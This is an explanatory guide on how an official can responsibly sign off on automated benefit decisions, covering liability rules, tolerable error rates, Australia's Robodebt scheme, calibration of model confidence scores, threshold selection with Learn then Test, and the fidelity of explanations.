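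GAO also thought the size of the team had determined the plan, which should have started from an appropriate level of risk and an acceptable error rate. DFAS's contractor had calculated that 6.5 staff could examine 1,000 manual vouchers a month if the ceiling rose to $500,000. The payment system, in use since 1968, also had a poor record. In recent data, $49 billion of its $198 billion in transactions were adjustments to payments already recorded. The Defense Department had abandoned the planned replacement after seven years of development.

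The new plan might well have caught more overpayments than the existing practice, and refusing it gave DFAS no extra staff to examine the other 53,500 large vouchers each month. But officers who relied on the plan without approval would have risked personal liability, and they could not have soundly estimated from DFAS's figures how many unexamined payments were wrong.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

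The records examiner who compared two totals was liable for the losses but had no control over the programs or the data. Madeleine Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, it protects the system that failed by putting the blame on the nearest person.

JFMIP considered it "unrealistic to hold only certifying and disbursing officers accountable". It proposed penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, for anyone else in the payment process whose negligence caused wrong payments, but it did not propose changing who had to repay the money. Defence law now goes further. The Department of Defense says it may appoint staff who supply certifying officers with information or services as "departmental accountable officials". If their negligence in this work leads to a wrong payment, they may have to repay the loss, alone or jointly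 with the officer.

This only partly answers Elish. The law presumes that the certifying officer was negligent unless the officer proves otherwise, but it does not presume that these other officials were. Agencies also do not have to appoint them. Both schemes apply to government staff, so they would not cover a company that supplies a faulty model. Agencies cannot protect the signer by agreement either. In 1989 GAO told the Treasury that a memorandum of understanding meant to shield its disbursing officers from liability would be void.

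JFMIP's rule on refusing to sign may protect a junior officer better than sanctions on other people. Before any money goes out, the rule passes the job of signing to someone with the authority to get the system repaired.

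## Stating the claim and the error that can be tolerated

A claim is the exact statement that the officer signs. "The renewals are accurate" is too vague, because nobody could say what would prove it false. The officer should write the claim before anyone gathers evidence, because it determines what needs to be counted. In the Columbus payment office, reviewers counted only the first error on each invoice, so nobody could later work out the total cost of the errors.

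Writing the claim first also removes the temptation to choose a tolerable error rate that fits the result. An officer who learns that 4% of stops were wrong before deciding what error rate is tolerable will feel some pressure to say 5%. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for organisations that use AI, warns that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risk wherever risk assessment leaves room for discretion.

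### The parts of a claim

| Part | What the benefits officer might write |
|---|---|
| Decisions | All renewals that the model processed, with stops and continuations counted separately |
| Period | Renewals due in April |
| System version | Version 4.2, using the income limit in force from 1 April |
| What counts as an error | A decision that is wrong under the benefit rules given the person's real circumstances, or that the evidence on file does not legally support |
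| Who judges | A caseworker who has not seen the model's recommendation, with a senior colleague for doubtful cases |
| Tolerable error rate | 2% of stops and 1% of continuations |
| Limit for serious errors | Four wrongful stops a month to households already behind with their rent |
| Limit for groups | 3% of stops in any group listed in advance, such as disabled people or people with irregular earnings |

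The claim also has a group limit because even a separate error rate for stops doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 stops are wrong, which is exactly 2%. If 200 of the stops concern people with irregular earnings, and 30 of the errors are among them, 15% of that group's stops are wrong.

The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, lists questions for public bodies to ask suppliers, including how accurate the system is, what it is intended for, and whether anyone has tested how its performance differs between demographic groups. The public body should update the answers after any significant change to the data or the model, so a claim about version 4.2 does not carry over to version 5. A supplier cannot set the tolerable error rate, because it depends on how much harm the public body is prepared to accept.

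The definition of an error needs the most care. Caetano and colleagues point out that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as an AI system requires. A caseworker told to stop payments to people who earn too much would probably pause before counting a one-off redundancy payment as income, but a model may simply count it.

### Setting the tolerable rate from harm

The officer needs separate error rates for wrongful continuations and wrongful stops, because their consequences differ. At an overall error rate of 1%, 200 of the month's decisions are wrong. If all 200 are wrongful continuations, the office loses £120,000 (£600 each), and nobody goes without money they are entitled to. If all 200 are wrongful stops, one stop in ten is wrong and 200 households lose their income by mistake.

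For stops, suppose that in 19 cases out of 20 the office pays the arrears within weeks, and the harm in borrowing, missed bills and staff time comes to £400. In the twentieth, the household loses its home or suffers some other damage that arrears cannot undo, which the office values at £10,000. The average harm is then

0.95 × £400 + 0.05 × £10,000 = £880.

Under GAO's cost test, with harm to the household counted as the loss, reviewing every stop at £20 each is worthwhile once more than 2.3% of stops (£20 / £880) are wrong, or about 45 households a month. The 2% in the claim is this percentage rounded down.

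More than half of the £880 comes from the rare errors that the office cannot reverse. The £10,000 is the least certain figure, and if it were £20,000, the limit would fall to 1.4%. The office could make more errors reversible by paying for an extra month while people appeal. If this cut the irreversible cases to one in a hundred, the average harm would fall to £496 and the limit would rise to 4%. But at £300 a month, the extra payments to the 1,700 people whose stops were correct would cost £510,000, whereas reviewing all 2,000 stops costs £40,000. The office might offer the extra month only to households in rent arrears.

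For continuations, the break-even rate of 3.3% would mean losing £360,000 a month. An officer whose budget can bear a loss of about £110,000 would set the limit at 1%, or 180 cases.

The present model meets the limit for continuations but badly fails the one for stops.

This calculation depends on two optimistic assumptions, that reviewers find every error and that an office can put a price on an eviction. A tolerable error rate also does not make any single error lawful, so the office still has to correct every mistake it finds.

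### Robodebt

Huq calls a system unsuitable when it processes every case as its designers intended but still fails to answer the legal question. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in this way nationwide between 2015 and 2019.

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the earnings people had declared with their tax records. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. They asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, contacted the employer. They could average a year's income across fortnights only after trying every other way to find the real figures.

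Robodebt made averaging the default. The department stopped asking employers and left each person to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual figure, the system spread their income evenly over the period and raised a debt for any apparent overpayment. The department expected to do about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

For example, a casual worker might stay on an employer's books all year but earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only in the fortnights without work and truthfully declares no earnings. The system spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight, and issues a demand for repayment of benefit she was entitled to.

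Officials had several warnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes advice given in November 2014 within the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. The department's policy staff wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that they could not see how anyone would defend the debts in a tribunal. In December, a lawyer in the department advised that such debts might be inconsistent with the law, and staff at Human Services recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%.

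In January 2015, Human Services asked its own lawyers three questions. Two were about requiring people to respond online, and the third was whether the department could apply the result automatically if they did not respond. The lawyers answered only those questions, so their advice did not address whether averaging was lawful. Anyone who later saw the advice on file could easily have assumed that lawyers had cleared the scheme.

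The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal difficulty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager had deliberately misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. The head of Social Services signed the proposal, and the minister relied on that signature. The earlier royal commission had questioned whether the minister dishonestly avoided an obvious inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this, noting that the proposal was one of 51 from the portfolio and that ministers had to trust what department heads had signed. That conclusion is fair to a busy minister, but it also means that the final approval rested on signatures with no legal opinion in favour of averaging behind them.

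The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process were unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million of this. The judge approved a further settlement that included $475 million in compensation.

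The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Albanese, then prime minister, quoted this verdict in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the preface to its report, which Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), the commission remarked on how little interest anyone seemed to have in ensuring the scheme was legal.

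### Why a check against the design would have passed

Suppose reviewers had drawn 300 Robodebt debts at random and checked each one against the system's design. They would have confirmed that the annual income matched the tax record, that the program had divided it correctly, and that the debt followed from the difference. The casual worker's debt would have passed every check. Unless the program had a fault, they would have found no errors.

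Glenn's investigation came close to such a check. Glenn examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. But the report also mentions a debt that fell from $5,874.53 to zero, and another that fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 when an official recalculated it from payslips. The department had not modelled how many debts were too high. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied. This would have been a much better check if the reviewers had obtained payslips.

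The royal commission found that Glenn's silence on the law gave the robodebt scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*. In fairness to Glenn, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

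Only about 2% of people appealed in a 2015 pilot, which had also seemed reassuring. But when the department wrote up the results, officials had decided only eight of the appeals. They had changed the outcome in seven, mostly to correct slight miscalculations. Most people in the pilot had not contacted the department after its first letter.

Even a check against payslips would have missed some unlawful debts. The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone, so a debt could be unlawful even if the average matched the person's real earnings. The benefits officer's definition of an error therefore includes decisions that the evidence does not legally support.

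A larger sample cannot settle whether the rule itself is lawful. The officer needs a written legal opinion on whether the office may stop a payment on the evidence the model uses. An opinion on whether it may send the notice automatically is not enough. The royal commission recommended attaching legal advice to such proposals when they go to Cabinet, and the government had implemented this by February 2026. The commission also recommended making the business rules of automated systems available to independent experts.

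### Reviewing every case, some cases or the system

Because 15% of stops are wrong and the limit is 2%, caseworkers should decide every stop. This costs £40,000 a month and prevents £264,000 of harm if they catch all 300 errors. Continuations are within their limit, so a monthly random sample is enough to check that they stay there. If a better model reduced wrongful stops to 1%, leaving stops unreviewed would cause £17,600 of harm, which is less than the cost of review. A sample might then be enough for stops too, although the office would have to give people the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

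Reviewing only the riskiest cases, as Human Services did before Robodebt, finds more errors per hour than reviewing cases chosen at random, but it leaves the other cases unchecked, as the utility-bill plan that GAO refused would have done. The officer would also need to review a random sample of those other cases.

Approving the system without regularly reviewing cases is enough for work such as sending reminder letters, where a mistake means somebody has to make a phone call. Stops and continuations need this approval as well as file review, because caseworkers who apply an unlawful rule will repeat its mistake in every file they check.

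### When nobody can test the claim

Some decisions leave the officer with nothing to test, such as an insurer's denial of treatment or an office's refusal of a training place because a model predicts that the applicant would drop out. The case against automating such decisions is that an officer can't responsibly sign a claim without some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether they should use AI for a task before asking how, and argue that automation removes the discretion that front-line staff use to respond to a person's situation.

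People also make mistakes, and often nobody counts them. Caetano and colleagues cite research showing that human decisions can be biased and inconsistent, and say that an organisation without a way to measure this may not know how good those decisions are. A caseworker's prediction about who will drop out is no easier to test than the model's, so the lack of a test is a reason to distrust both.

A system that is as accurate as the staff it replaces can still do far more harm if it makes far more decisions. If 5% of the 20,000 manual reviews in Australia had been wrong, the errors would have affected 1,000 people a year. The same error rate across 783,000 reviews would affect 39,150.

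An office can learn something about human error without knowing the right answers. It could give the same 300 files to two caseworkers, who decide each one separately. If each file needs a yes-or-no decision with one right answer, and the caseworkers disagree on 30 files, one of them is wrong on each of those 30. That makes at least 30 errors in 600 decisions, an average error rate of at least 5%. The rate could be much higher, because they may also agree on wrong answers. The benefits office should run this test before anyone says that the model is better or worse than its staff.

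It may be better to change how the training places are allocated. The office could draw lots among applicants who meet conditions that somebody can check, such as age and previous qualifications. The officer could then sign a claim that everyone in the draw met those conditions, and a reviewer could test that claim.

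## What a confidence score tells the signer

The benefits officer's claim has to include an error rate for stops, and the model already attaches a score to each one, such as "stop, 0.97". The officer could set a confidence threshold, letting every stop that scores above, say, 0.95 go out without review. Whether the officer can rely on that threshold, or read 0.97 as a 3% chance of error, depends on how the model produced the scores and on whether anyone has compared such scores with correct answers.

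### Where scores come from

Many models choose from a fixed list of options, such as "stop" and "continue". They give each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The highest probability usually serves as the confidence score. In 2026 companies began to offer typed decision models, which do this for any question and list of options the user writes. The first was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. According to *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, a question can have up to 255 options, and much of the appeal is that the probabilities are supposed to match how often the answers are right, so that other software can act on them.

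A large language model writes text instead, so somebody has to derive a score. One way is to use the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words it produces one at a time. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, the geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, its score is the cube root of their product, 0.89. This measures how predictable the wording was, so a wrong answer can get a high score. A variant called P(True) is to show the model its answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score.

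Asking the model for a number is simpler. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its answer and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to typed decision models, warns that the reply depends on the wording of the request. Language models also tend to overstate their confidence, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, can make this worse.

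Another method is to ask the model the same question, say, ten times and use the share of answers that agree with the one being scored. A model that always misreads fortnightly pay as weekly would score 1.0 on this measure.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of these methods on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. Agreement correlated most strongly with being right, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the scores was reliable enough to be the only basis for withholding an answer. On 50 problems from a mathematics competition, the model stated a usable confidence for only three. Its stated confidence averaged 0.92, although it solved very few of the problems.

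### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all its answers with a given score, the share that are right equals the score:

P(answer is right | score = c) = c.

The standard way to test this is to sort answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

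ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average score|.

Caseworkers in the benefits office decide every proposed stop, so the office can compare their decisions with the model's scores. Suppose the 2,000 stops look like this:

| Score | Stops | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 0.97 | 900 | 90% | 0.07 |
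| 0.75 to 0.95 | 600 | 0.85 | 510 | 85% | 0 |
| Below 0.75 | 400 | 0.65 | 290 | 72.5% | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.05. In the top band, where the office would most like to skip review, 100 households would lose their payment by mistake, compared with the 30 implied by the scores. A supplier could still call the model well calibrated by comparing only the average score over all stops, 0.87, with the share of stops that are right, 85%.

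The same confidence score can mean different things from different models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that decision models differed much more in calibration than in accuracy. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 2.6% for Cygnet and 26.6% for Vega-27B. Scores taken from the token probabilities of Gemma, a Google language model, averaged 0.98, although only 79% of its answers were right. Vega-27B was right about as often, at 78%, but its average score was 0.51. An office that replaced Gemma with Vega-27B and kept its threshold at 0.9 would go from accepting nearly every answer to accepting far fewer, even though the two models are about equally accurate.

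### Why the score cannot settle a single case

Suppose the supplier corrects the scores in the top band, so that 970 of 1,000 stops with a score of 0.97 are right. The officer cannot use the score to tell which 30 are wrong, because all 1,000 have the same one.

Other information can sometimes show which answers are likely to be wrong. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a score of 0.8. It gets 80% right and confuses minutes with hours in the other 20%. Its ECE is zero, yet anyone who knows which questions involve converting minutes to hours can predict every failure. If the benefits model gave every stop a score of 0.85 and all 300 errors concerned people paid fortnightly, it would also be perfectly calibrated, but a claimant with a fortnightly payslip would face a risk of error far higher than 15%.

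Even the highest possible score leaves some doubt. In one test, Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean a probability as low as 0.995, at which about four errors in 728 answers would be expected.

### Choosing a threshold

An office that wants to accept high-scoring answers without review has to choose the score threshold using labelled cases, where someone has established the right answer. The obvious method, which statisticians call using the point estimate, is to take the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers in the sample meet the accuracy target. This tends to select a threshold where the true accuracy is very close to the target, so the accepted answers are roughly as likely to miss the target on new cases as to meet it.

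Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a stricter method. In the benefits office it would work as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, the office sets the highest error rate it will accept, the risk it will take of choosing a bad threshold, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. Caseworkers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's recommendations.
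3. The office starts with the highest threshold, takes the n sampled cases that score above it, and counts the model's errors, k.
4. It calculates how likely it would be to see k errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. If that probability, the p-value, is no greater than the risk set in step 1, the threshold passes and the office tests the next one down.
5. It stops at the first failure and uses the lowest threshold that passed.

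With a limit of 5%, the p-value is the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. Suppose the supplier improves the model, and the office tests it with a 5% limit and a 5% risk. (Its real limit for stops is 2%, which would need a larger sample.)

| Threshold | Cases above it | Errors | Error rate in sample | p-value | Result |
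|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0.017 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 220 | 7 | 3.2% | 0.137 | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | Not tested | |

Learn then Test selects a threshold of 0.97, while the point estimate would select 0.80. At 0.90 the sample's error rate is well below 5%, but a model with a true error rate of 5% would have a rate that low in about one sample in seven.

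Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the office can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

The method works for any model, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. If the model is poor, no threshold passes and people review everything. But the calculation assumes that the labelled cases and the future cases come independently from the same source. If the office labels cases in March and the income limit changes in April, the p-values apply only to cases under the old limit.

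### The smallest useful sample

With no errors at all, how many labelled cases does the office need before it can promise 95% accuracy? If the true error rate were 5%, each case would have a 0.95 chance of being right, and n cases in a row would all be right with probability 0.95^n. For this to be no more than 5%,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4,

so the office needs 59. With 58 the probability is still 5.1%. A single error raises the requirement to 93. For the benefits office's own limits, the error-free minimum is 149 cases for stops (2%) and 299 for continuations (1%).

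Only cases that score above the threshold are usable. If half of the stops score above it, getting 59 usable cases means labelling about 118 stops. Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *ThinkJev* (2026), which uses Learn then Test to decide when a fast model may answer alone, treats all variants of one question template as a single case. A benefits office should be similarly careful about counting 59 renewals as separate cases if they all rest on payslips from one employer.

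One of the 95% figures in this calculation is the promised accuracy. The other means that at most 5% of possible samples would lead the procedure to select a threshold that falls short of that accuracy.

### How often promises held

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, October 2026, revised December 2026) tested such promises on typed decision models. It compared Jev with five versions of Laya, a model that anyone can download. The main test used 2,000 short requests to a voice assistant, in Portuguese and in English. For each request, the model had to pick what the user wanted from five options. Jev was right 94.7% of the time in Portuguese and 96.2% in English. The multilingual version of Laya was right 73.1% of the time in Portuguese, and 97.3% after further training on 11,274 labelled requests.

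Each evaluation treated the available cases as the whole population. It drew a calibration sample from them, chose a threshold, and checked whether the accepted answers in the whole population reached the promised accuracy, such as 95% or 99%. It repeated these steps 2,000 to 10,000 times, and a promise counted as broken if it failed in clearly more than 5% of the draws.

Thresholds chosen by point estimate broke the promise in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test kept it in all 190, but accepted fewer answers. The average number accepted per 1,000 fell from 659 to 478 for Jev, and from 277 to 89 for Laya without further training. A slightly less strict Bayesian rule accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations, but it has no comparable guarantee and clearly broke the promise once.

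Many of the 190 evaluations reuse the same requests in different languages, so they are not all independent, and Brom and Weigang label the comparison exploratory. A rule that accepts nothing also counts as meeting its guarantee. This happened when the models rated the truth of political claims from the text alone, because they were wrong too often for any threshold to qualify. Still, the theory predicts the point estimate's failure, and Brom and Weigang cite other studies that found the same. An officer who receives a threshold from a supplier should ask which method produced it.

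### When new cases differ from the sample

Brom and Weigang then tried the thresholds on about 3,000 further requests in each language, from the same collection but outside the original 2,000. The Learn then Test guarantee still held in four of six cases. The retrained Laya was only one point less accurate on the new requests (96.5% instead of 97.5%), but its guarantee of 99% accuracy failed in 30% of the draws.

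Changing the language had a larger effect. The collection contains the same requests in 52 locales, which are languages or regional versions of them. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on US English, with a promise of 95%, and applied it to the other 51. The promise held in eight of them. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the promise. The promise held in every locale where accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and failed in every locale where the drop was 1.2 or more.

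Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language, so an officer who checked only calibration would have seen no problem. Its confidence scores seem to have fallen along with its accuracy, but the English threshold was so low that it accepted more than 99% of answers, and most of the weaker answers in other languages probably passed too. Calibration can also fail when the subject changes. Jev's ECE was 0.020 on Portuguese voice requests and 0.171 on tweets about finance.

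Ordinary typing mistakes could also break a promise. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean text and then added typos, removed accents and punctuation, and swapped neighbouring words. Under typos or a mixture of these changes, Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but its 95% promise failed in 9 of 12 conditions, and the retrained Laya's failed in 11 of 12. In a separate test, a program searched for the single most damaging typo in each request and changed 27.5% of the retrained Laya's decisions in Portuguese. Random typos would change far fewer. The scores did not show which decisions were fragile, since those the program changed had a median score of 0.9999 before the typo.

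For the benefits office, this means labelling files in the condition they arrive in, including crooked scans and misspelt employer names, and checking each main type of claimant and each main language separately.

### What the "confidence" field contains

Software that runs a model may return a field called "confidence" next to the probabilities. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined this field for seven typed decision models running on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The study, from November 2026, found that the field adds no information about uncertainty. Ollama calculates it from the probabilities with a fixed formula. With K options,

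confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

An earlier version of Ollama used a different formula, which measured how evenly the probability was spread over all the options. In Delaunay's example of three options with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula returns 0.632 and the new one 0.844, and neither is the probability that the answer is right.

By the same formulas, a stop with a probability of 0.97, against 0.03 for continuing, would have a "confidence" of 0.81 in the old version and 0.94 in the new one. If the office had set its threshold at 0.90 on this field, that stop would have gone out without review after a software update, even though neither the model nor the case had changed. Jev's own field also uses the new formula, according to its documentation.

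For a fixed number of options, the new formula ranks answers in the same order as their highest probabilities, so it does no harm if the office sets the threshold on the same field it later uses. The field can mislead if somebody merges options afterwards. Delaunay gives the example of an answer with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the final decision treats the last two options as one. The merged option wins with 0.60, but the field still shows 0.10, which was calculated from the 0.40.

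How the office asks the question also affects the answers behind the score. In Delaunay's tests on invented emergency notes, when five models were asked whether each patient needed immediate care, they answered "yes" for most patients who were urgent but stable. Their accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points once the question specified life-saving resuscitation and excluded urgent cases. Asking one model two questions in a single request changed 15% of its answers to one of them. The "system version" in the officer's claim should therefore cover the model, the software version and the exact wording of the question.

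### Repairing scores

Recalibration can correct a model's scores if they are consistently too high or too low. A common method, temperature scaling, uses labelled cases to find one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Delaunay used it to cut the ECE of one small model from 0.189 to 0.037. Further training can also help language models, though often only partly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the scores combined stated confidence with agreement between answers. Training reduced their ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on unfamiliar kinds. An ECE of 18.2 points is still far too high for a signer with a limit of 2%.

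Dey and colleagues explain that recalibration cannot remove all of a score's error. In their example of minutes and hours, suppose the model had originally given every answer a score of 0.9. Lowering this to the correct 0.8 reduces the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes from giving two kinds of question the same score, and adjusting that score cannot separate them. Someone has to add information that the score lacks, such as whether a payslip is weekly or fortnightly.

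They also developed a repair for settings where nobody has labelled the new cases, using a second model to predict whether answers are right. In tests on two small language models, it reduced squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a correction fitted to labelled cases from the original setting. But better scores did not always lead to better decisions. In one test, answers needed a score of 0.90 to be accepted without review. Refitting the repair lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. Dey and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the old and repaired scores on labelled cases before switching, and then looking for groups of errors that remain.

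### Using scores to direct review

Confidence scores are much more useful for ranking cases than for certifying them. Brom and Weigang measured ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models they tested had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96.

Ranking answers by confidence score can save reviewers a lot of work. Jev made 53 errors in 1,000 Portuguese requests, and 32 of them were among the 10% of answers with the lowest scores. Reviewing a random 10% would find about five. The office would review about three answers for each error it caught in the lowest 10%, and about six in the next 10%. Further review would catch almost nothing, although a few errors would remain among the answers with the highest scores.

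This is a good reason to keep using scores, even badly calibrated ones, when reviewers are short of time. In the benefits office, 27.5% of the stops in the lowest band are wrong, so caseworkers who cannot finish all 2,000 should start there. But 190 of the 300 errors are in the other two bands, so the office would also need to check a random sample of the rest, which could be stratified by score band.

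A low score helps only if it changes what happens next. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if it gives the same answers however unsure it is. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model to choose between "yes", "no" and "to be decided", so that it can pass a doubtful case to a person without relying only on a threshold. The model was right on 82.6% of about 44,600 test cases but was weakest on "to be decided", so the office also has to test how well the model decides when to hand over a case.

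### What the officer can infer from "0.97"

If the office has recently checked the scores against its own cases, the officer can infer that about 3 in 100 stops with this score are wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of an error. Brom and Weigang show that, with calibrated scores, the cheapest rule is to accept an answer without review only if its score is above

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

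This is GAO's cost test applied to a single case. At the office's costs, the threshold is 0.977 for stops and 0.967 for continuations, so a stop at 0.97 should go to a caseworker but a continuation at 0.97 need not. If 10% of the stops in the top band are wrong, as in the office's table, a stop at 0.98 would still go through unchecked under the formula, although checking it would be well worth the cost.

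Without such a check, the officer knows only that the model strongly preferred "stop" to "continue".

What counts as "right" also depends on who labelled the cases. If the office compares the model with past decisions, 0.97 estimates how often a caseworker would have agreed, including when the caseworker was wrong. If Robodebt's designers had calibrated a model against their own averaging rule, the casual worker who owed nothing could have received a debt notice with a score of 0.99. The officer needs caseworkers to work out the correct answers from the real payslips, and a lawyer to judge whether the rule is lawful.

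The household also cannot learn from the score why it lost its payment. A high score doesn't make the model's stated reason more trustworthy either, since Brom and Weigang found only a weak and inconsistent link between confidence and the fidelity of explanations.

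## What an explanation tells the signer

Many systems attach an explanation to each decision, such as a list of the inputs that counted most, a paragraph of reasoning or a quotation from the file. People who lose a payment may have a legal right to an explanation. The officer and the caseworkers use it to check whether the decision is right, but most kinds of explanation do not help much with that.

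### One stop explained in five ways

Suppose the income limit is £450 a week. A school cleaner earns £640 a fortnight, or £320 a week, so she qualifies. The model wrongly treats the £640 as weekly pay and recommends stopping her payment. A system could explain this recommendation in at least five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
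| Inputs that mattered | A highlight on the £640, with rent and household details far behind | Confirm that the decision turned on pay and not on something irrelevant |
| Change that would reverse the decision | "Continue if pay is £450 or less" | See how far the case is from the limit |
| Stated reasoning | "She earns £640 a week, which is above the limit" | Look for a statement to check |
| Quoted evidence | The line of the payslip with the amount and the dates, linked to the original | Compare the dates with the model's reading |
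| Derivation from rules | Pay £640; period weekly (assumed, dates unclear); limit £450; stop | Check each fact and step, starting with the assumption |

The highlight is accurate, because the £640 did decide the case. But it would look the same for somebody who earns £640 a week and should lose the payment. The stated reasoning shows the mistake ("a week"), though a caseworker with 40 files to review could easily miss it.

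The reversing condition is more useful to the cleaner than to the office. She knows she earns £320 a week, so a letter giving the £450 limit would show her that something had gone wrong. The condition would also help the caseworker if the system varied the pay period as well as the amount, since "continue if the pay is fortnightly" is a good reason to open the payslip.

The signer can spot the mistake in seconds from the quoted line, because its dates cover two weeks. The derivation takes longer to read, but it labels the pay period as an assumption.

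### Testing fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Researchers usually test it by removing or altering inputs and running the model again. Delaunay uses two measures, where p is the probability the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(all inputs) − p(all inputs except the top-ranked ones)

sufficiency = p(all inputs) − p(top-ranked inputs only)

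A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the model gives the cleaner's stop a probability of 0.97. Removing the pay figure lowers this to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.77. Keeping only the pay figure gives 0.95, so sufficiency is 0.02. The highlight on the £640 is therefore very faithful, even though the stop is wrong.

Removing one input at a time can mislead when several inputs support the same answer. If the file contains two payslips, deleting either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Delaunay describes a note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. The model correctly classified the case as needing immediate care, with a probability of 0.987, and removing any single word lowered that by less than 0.01. Ranking the words by these tiny changes put "glasses" third, from a remark that the patient wears them for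 reading.

Better methods remove inputs in many combinations. The Shapley value, for example, is the average effect of adding an input, across every order in which the inputs could be added. Delaunay compared the methods on rules whose correct explanation was known, such as an instruction to treat a patient as urgent if the note contains either of two code words. Code words made up only 64% of the words that single-word removal ranked highest, compared with 97% to 99% of those that the Shapley methods ranked highest.

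An officer who approves a system also wants to predict how it will treat the next case. Delaunay tested whether explanations help with this by asking four other models to predict 55 decisions. With a Shapley ranking of the important words, the largest model got 80% right, the same as with no explanation. Its accuracy rose to 98% when the explanation also showed whether two words were substitutes or worked only together. One other model improved about as much, but the remaining two improved little or not at all.

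To compare confidence with fidelity, Brom and Weigang deleted words from 1,000 requests in order of importance and recorded how quickly the probability of the decision fell. A faster fall means a more faithful explanation. In four tests on versions of the Laya model, the correlation between the original probability and the area under this curve was +0.25, −0.38, −0.13 and +0.09. More confident answers had more faithful explanations where the correlation was negative and less faithful ones where it was positive, so the direction of the relationship depended on the version and language.

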